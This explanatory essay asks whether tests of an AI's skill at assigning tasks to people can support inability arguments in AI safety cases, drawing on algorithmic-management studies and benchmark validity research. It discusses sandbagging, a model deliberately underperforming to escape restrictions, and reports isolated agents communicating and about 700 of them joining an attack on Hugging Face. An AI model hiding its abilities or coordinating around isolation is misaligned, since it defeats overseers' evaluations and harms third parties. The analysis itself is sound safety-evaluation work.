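A government agency in Peru finished a smaller share of its cases when an optimisation program took over assignment from managers, but probably not because workers rejected the program's authority. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts, and the program chose them for the other 56. Analysts finished about 40% of all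 cases by the end of the year. The share was about 5 percentage points lower under the program, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the program had no effect.

The managers had information about the analysts that the program lacked. Under managers, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. Under the program, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. The loss was concentrated in complex cases. It was mainly a failure to use knowledge about skills, which is closer to a learning loss than to a refusal to cooperate. However, the study relied on administrative records, which do not show what the analysts thought of the program.

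In the Alibaba experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the assignment rule the same and changed who appeared to apply it, while the Peruvian experiment changed the assignments themselves. A tester who replaces a human manager with an AI and compares only the final output can't tell whether the workers reacted to the AI or to its choices.

The agency also departed from the program's plan, moving about 6% of the original cases to other analysts and substantially altering some of the lists. These changes may have been routine administration, but a program that treats the submitted assignment as final does not account for them either.

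Ferreira and Cermeño León also tested a milder use of the algorithm, in which some cases came with suggested completion dates that analysts could ignore. The suggestions raised timely completion by about 4 points. The benefit seemed to come mostly from cases that managers had assigned, which would fit the idea that people take an algorithm's advice more readily when it doesn't also assign their work. But the difference between the two groups of analysts was too uncertain to establish this.

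### Lower pay from an AI manager

Dong and colleagues tested how people react when an AI judges their work and sets their pay. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After every round, a manager rated each worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed human-defined rules paid 18 cents, and another AI, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents. Workers considered the first AI as fair as the human managers even though it paid about 40% less, and the researchers found no clear drop in motivation. Workers considered the second AI less fair, and it lowered their motivation.

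Under human managers, workers felt unfairly treated when their rating was lower than their own opinion of their skill. This reaction was much weaker under the first AI, but it returned when a human manager delivered the ratings after seeing that AI's recommendations. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to take a low rating as disrespect when it comes from a machine.

The evidence that motivation survived the pay cut is weaker than the paper's title implies. Under the first AI, motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 on the researchers' scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. The fall could therefore have been as large as the 0.14 under the harsher AI. The workers also had no way to talk to one another, so they could not compare pay or protest together. The managers in this experiment rated and paid people but did not assign tasks.

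Acceptance is not always a sign of good leadership, either. If a tester counted the absence of complaints as success, the first AI would do well even though it paid people less than human managers did, because the lower pay did not upset them. Legitimacy, as used here, describes what workers believe about an assigner, and they may be wrong.

The warehouse system, the Peruvian program and the two Minecraft managers were also much simpler than an LLM that can explain its decisions and negotiate. An employer or an experimenter backed each of them. A warehouse worker who ignored the system would still have had to answer to Alibaba. An AI agent that recruited strangers over the internet would have no such backing and would have to rely on money and persuasion.

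### Why the matrix cannot hold the answer

Whether workers accept an assigner's authority can change which assignment is best. A tester who knew how hard each worker would work for a given assigner could adjust the matrix, as they could for a disliked task. Suppose B doubts the assigner's right to decide and works less hard on every task. If B's output falls below 75% of the figures in the matrix, A3-B1-C2 is no longer the best assignment. At 70%, it produces 16.6 units, while A1-B3-C2 produces 16.8, because B's reduced effort lowers output least on task 3.

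But B's 70% may change if the assigner holds a vote, gives a good reason or admits a mistake.

Earlier rounds have a similar effect. Suppose the assigner persuades A to take task 3 in the first round by promising task 1 in the second. According to the matrix, the team would produce 18 units in the second round if the assigner keeps the promise and 19 if it breaks it. A marker who relies on the matrix gives the assigner 0.25 for keeping its word and 1 for breaking it. But if A reacts to the broken promise by producing less than 5 on task 3, the team produces less than 18. A is also unlikely to believe the assigner's next promise after a broken one.

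To calculate the true optimum, the tester would have to know how every worker would react to everything the assigner might say, after every possible history. An LLM can phrase an announcement in countless ways, so no table could list them all. The tester could instead limit the AI to a few options. For example, a plain order might get 90% of the output in the matrix, while a discussion gets 100% but takes time worth 1 unit. The best plan is then to hold a discussion and choose A3-B1-C2, which produces a net 18 units, compared with 17.1 for ordering the same assignment.

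The right answer then depends on percentages that the tester made up, as it does with effort rules. The experiments are little help in choosing better ones. Letting people decide by vote increased cooperation in one setting and had no detectable effect in another, and people may see algorithmic assignment as fairer or less fair than a human decision.

### Can better followers solve the problem?

If simulated workers always comply, an AI that bullies them gets the same output as one that consults them. The bullying AI may even score higher, because consultation uses up messages or rounds. LLM workers are somewhat less predictable, and the teams described earlier often failed to follow their expert even when the researchers told them to. But LLM workers' habit of compromising is weak evidence of how a person would react to an order from an AI.

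A tester could make the workers less obedient by programming them to refuse, bargain or quit under certain conditions, or by having an LLM play a worker who resents decisions made without consultation. Such a test could reveal obvious weaknesses in an AI, such as ignoring objections, breaking promises or having no plan for replacing a worker who leaves.

The size of the effects would be harder to trust. If simulated workers produce 10% more after a consultation, the tester needs evidence that real workers would do the same. The tester would have to compare simulated workers with people in new experiments, because an LLM may reproduce a published result it learned from the paper. The tester would also have to repeat the comparison when the type of work or the AI's style of communication changed.

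Experiments with people avoid this difficulty. The tester could keep the assignment the same, let the AI present it in different ways, and record how much people produce and how many refuse or leave. A small experiment might detect large effects, since the 24-point difference among supporters of the fine came from only 88 people. Small effects require far more data. A tester would need about 1,500 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% in the share of tasks finished on time.

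Most laboratory experiments are also too short to show how trust builds or breaks down. Dong and colleagues' experiment lasted about 40 minutes. Participants in such studies have agreed to follow the rules, and they may obey the AI because they trust the experimenter. Field experiments can last longer and involve people's real jobs, but there the employer's authority supports the AI instead.

Even an excellent experiment with people can only compare the approaches it includes. It might show that workers produced more when the AI consulted them than when it gave orders, but a third approach could have worked better than both. The Hungarian algorithm proves that no assignment of A, B and C can produce more than 19 units if each worker produces the amount listed in the matrix, but there is no comparable proof that an AI has found the best way to get them to do the work.

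## What does a high or low score show about an AI's ability to organise people?

A normalised score of 0.9 on a hidden-skill test, if well above what a short program can reach, shows that an AI can learn what workers can do from the kinds of evidence in the test and match them to tasks. The test doesn't measure whether people would do those tasks for it. If workers resent its decisions, a team can get less done under an assigner with a perfect score than under a weaker one.

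A high score is firm evidence that an AI can assign tasks well. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers can easily prove that an AI has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but that proving it lacks one is much harder. If an AI scores 0.9, its developer can no longer argue that it couldn't work out who should do what. To argue that the AI is unable to organise people, the developer would have to show that it lacks some other ability, such as getting strangers to cooperate, which needs a separate test.

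Memorised answers are less of a worry on this test than on many others. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that LLMs may have seen the questions of published psychological tests during training. If a program draws a new skill matrix every time, there are no answers to memorise. However, a developer could train a model on thousands of matrices from the same program, and a high score would then show less about how the model would cope in an unfamiliar workplace.

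### The case for relying on a low score

A developer who wants to use a low score in an inability argument could reason as follows:

1. The harmful plan requires someone to organise people.
2. Organising people requires finding out what they can do and giving them suitable tasks.
3. The test requires only this, and its workers never lie to get a better task, hold back effort or refuse.
4. The AI fails even under these conditions, so it would also fail at the plan.

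*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning about cyberattacks. It recommends testing whether a model could help with the "easiest" ways of causing harm, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. A model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ways.

This reasoning works if the harder task includes the easier one. For example, someone who cannot lift 20 kilograms cannot lift 40, but someone who cannot do long division may still run a shop well with a calculator. The argument about organising people fails if the plan can succeed without a good assigner, or if the AI is better at assigning tasks than its score indicates.

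### Plans that can do without a good assigner

Some plans can succeed without a good assignment. Suppose a plan in the running example needs 18 units of output. Four of the six assignments produce at least that much, so an AI that assigns at random succeeds two times in three, even though its normalised score averages 0. With three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 96%. If the plan needs only 16 units, all six assignments produce enough. The developer therefore has to show both how badly the AI assigns and how good an assignment the plan requires.

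Workers may also correct a bad assignment themselves. Suppose the AI assigns tasks at random, but any two workers can then swap if this raises the team's output, and they always make the most valuable swap available. They reach the optimum from five of the six assignments, counting the optimum itself. Only A2-B3-C1 leaves them stuck at 18, because no single swap improves it. The average total is 18.83, a normalised score of 0.88, although the AI contributed nothing. To make these swaps, the workers have to know their skills and care about the team's total, since A may have to give up task 1 and produce 6 units instead of 9.

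Assignment matters most when each worker can do only one of the tasks. If ten such specialists get their tasks at random, on average only one gets the right task. But specialists usually know what they specialise in, so they have the least need for a manager to tell them which task to do. An exception would be a plan that must be kept secret from the workers, because people cannot choose between tasks they don't know about.

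A person who knows the workers could give the AI a skill matrix, and a solver could work out the assignment. In the earlier example, the AI chose A1-B2-C3 although its own estimates favoured A3-B2-C1. A solver using those estimates would have raised its normalised score from −1.25 to 0.25. An inability argument therefore has to cover the AI together with any tools and people likely to help it, and a test of the AI alone covers only part of that.

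Finally, an AI may organise other AI agents instead of people. If they are identical copies of itself with the same tools and information, every assignment is equally good, so an assignment test cannot measure how well it runs the group. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated on a shared message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model's low score at managing people is no evidence that a group of agents would be unable to act together in this way.

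### When the score understates the ability

According to Goemans and colleagues, a test may fail to bring out what a model can do either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose.

How hard the testers have to try depends on who might misuse the model. For an amateur with a chatbot, a modest effort may be enough. For a well-funded organisation, testers should try many prompts, give the model tools and train it further on examples of the task, continuing until more work brings little improvement. A test that skips the training can miss a lot, as it would have with the research model described earlier, which never delegated until its developers trained it to.

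Testers can check whether prompting explains a low assignment score by training the model on some matrices and testing it on others. If the score stays low, prompting is no longer a likely explanation. For many tasks, people have to write the training examples by hand, which is slow and expensive, but a solver can supply the correct answers to as many matrices as the testers want. Good interviews are harder to produce in bulk, so this check works better for assignment loss than for learning loss.

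Training can also fail to bring out an ability. Clymer and colleagues mention that the examples may be too few or too similar, that the training itself may go wrong, and that the model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one in the examples. For instance, an LLM might be poor at imitating the steps of the Hungarian algorithm but good at improving a rough assignment by swapping workers.

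Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to rule out. A model might do this to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. Goemans and colleagues thought that 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but that judgement may not hold for newer models. They also consider sandbagging less important when the only concern is misuse by people. It matters more if the concern is that an AI might pursue its own plans, because it would have a reason to hide what it can do.

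A tester who knows the right answer can work out how much output the AI lost, but not whether it did so on purpose. Even a score far below chance is not necessarily deliberate, since an assigner who honestly takes the largest number left at each step scores −1.25 in the running example. Further training can provide some reassurance, because a model that was only pretending to do badly might start to do well, but Goemans and colleagues accept that this method can miss hidden abilities.

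### Do an AI's abilities come as a bundle?

An assignment test might still provide evidence about the rest of leadership if the abilities involved usually go together. In people they do to some extent, which probably helps to explain why Assignment Game scores predict success as a manager. Whether an AI's score supports the same conclusion is a matter of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. The paper reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for LLMs, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

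According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by letting something irrelevant influence the score. Assignment tests leave out much of leadership. They can also include irrelevant difficulties, such as a limit on answer length or a strict format for the table of estimates.

A narrow test of people can still be useful if high scorers also tend to be good at the things it leaves out. But the reasons for that link may not apply to AI. People do well in the Assignment Game partly by keeping track of many figures under time pressure. An LLM that has every figure in its prompt, or can run a solver, may get the same score without that ability.

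There is considerable evidence that LLMs' abilities are correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor, a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same organisation, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well.

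However, part of this pattern arises because newer LLMs are better at most things. If two tests each correlated 0.7 with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate about 0.5 with each other. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. The common factor is still strong, but weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

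Other results show that LLMs that are strong in one ability are not always strong in another. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports correlations between LLMs' cognitive functions ranging from −0.70 to 0.91, so models that are better at one thing are sometimes worse at another. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compares how 37 benchmarks cluster with the usual classification of human abilities, and concludes that abilities that are similar in people do not necessarily go together in LLMs.

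*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that AI models' different abilities may be becoming less closely correlated. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. This is weak evidence, because the later group contained only four models.

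None of this shows whether leading people belongs to the bundle. Zhu's benchmarks cover areas like academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and simulated professional work, but apparently not leadership. A model that is good at all of these might also be good at leading people, but we would have to measure that to find out.

### Testing the test on real teams

If a score serves as a stand-in for a real ability, Freiesleben explains, researchers should check that the two correlate. This is called criterion validity. For assignment tests, they could adapt the method that Weidmann, Xu and Deming used for human leaders:

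1. Give a range of AI systems the hidden-skill test, and publish the scores and a prediction before going further.
2. Measure how well each AI solves the teams' problems alone.
3. Assign each AI at random to lead several teams of people, on work that requires both assigning tasks and winning cooperation.
4. Estimate each AI's contribution as for the human leaders, adjusting for its own problem-solving ability.
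5. Check whether the AIs with higher assignment scores contribute more.

A test of an AI's ability to organise people should use human followers. In the experiment by Weidmann and his coauthors, a leader's ability to recognise emotions had a correlation of 0.45 with success in human teams and 0.37 in AI teams. The difference could be due to chance, but a test with AI followers might understate how much this ability matters when leading people.

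The main difficulty is finding enough AI leaders. Weidmann, Xu and Deming had 249 human leaders, but far fewer LLMs differ substantially from one another. Researchers would need about 146 leaders to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, the figure for managers chosen by lottery. With 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.59 or more. Testing each model with hundreds of teams would make its result more precise but would not add any models. Running one model at several settings adds less than it seems to, because the results will be similar.

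If newer models are better at both assigning tasks and leading, the two abilities will correlate even if neither depends on the other. Researchers would do better to compare models released at about the same time, or to adjust for release date as Zhu does. They should also give the models a plain arithmetic test, because if arithmetic predicts leadership as well as assignment does, the assignment test adds little.

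If the correlation were strong, a low assignment score would be some evidence of poor leadership in general, at least for models similar to those in the experiment. If it were close to zero, the score would be evidence only about assignment. The correlation might not hold for models trained with new methods, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment from time to time.

### What a safety case needs from the score

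A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The template by Goemans and colleagues divides an inability argument into steps. Applied to organising people, it might look like this:

| Step | What the developer has to show | What an assignment test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Who might use the AI to organise people, and for what harmful plan | Nothing |
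| Proxy task | An AI that fails the test would also fail at the plan | A well-defined task, relevant only if the plan depends on good assignment |
| Threshold | Which score would be high enough to cause concern | A precise scale, but not the dangerous point on it |
| Evaluation | The low score reflects a real limit | Any number of new problems, with correct answers for training |

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by comparing people at different levels of skill. In their example, a model is of concern if it raises a person without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A tester could similarly give the hidden-skill test to experienced managers, and to people with no management experience, with and without the AI's help. If the inexperienced people score 0.3 alone and 0.35 with the AI, while the managers score 0.6, the AI helps only a little. But if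 the managers also scored 0.3, the tester could not tell whether the AI had raised anyone to their level.

Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly. An assignment test makes this easy because the tester controls the difficulty. For example, if the assigner knows the three rows of the matrix but not whose they are, even a perfect assigner averages 0 in a single round. A developer who reports a low score should therefore report the best achievable score next to it, and ideally let someone else choose the settings.

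The argument is stronger if the AI fails by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a task to see how far a system is from the dangerous level. An AI that fails with three honest workers, even when given the skill matrix, is a long way from being able to run a large team of strangers, but one that fails only when there are 20 workers with hidden skills may be quite close.

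### How long an inability claim lasts

An inability claim has to remain true throughout what Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window, the time the system is in use before its next assessment. A model doesn't become more capable when its successors do, but its developer may update it, and users may find better prompts or connect it to new tools. If anyone can download the model, users can also train it further, and the developer can't withdraw the copies already downloaded.

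Claims about AI models in general, or about a developer's next model, depend on how fast models are improving. Suppose the best models score 25 points below the level of concern on a scale where 100 is optimal. If scores rose as fast as they did on the scheduling test by Fish and colleagues, by about 50 points a year, the gap would close in six months. The true gap could also be smaller, or there may be none, because a score from only 12 matrices can easily be off by 25 points, as calculated earlier.

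The developer should therefore give the claim an expiry date well before the gap is likely to close, and repeat the test whenever the model or its tools change substantially. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak evidence about very powerful systems, which would probably have some of those capabilities.

Guidance from 2026 still includes inability arguments, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that they will become less important as systems cross more thresholds. Developers will then have to show that safeguards prevent harm, or that the system reliably avoids causing it. The stakes will probably be higher by then, so it would be risky to wait until scores rise before working on those arguments.
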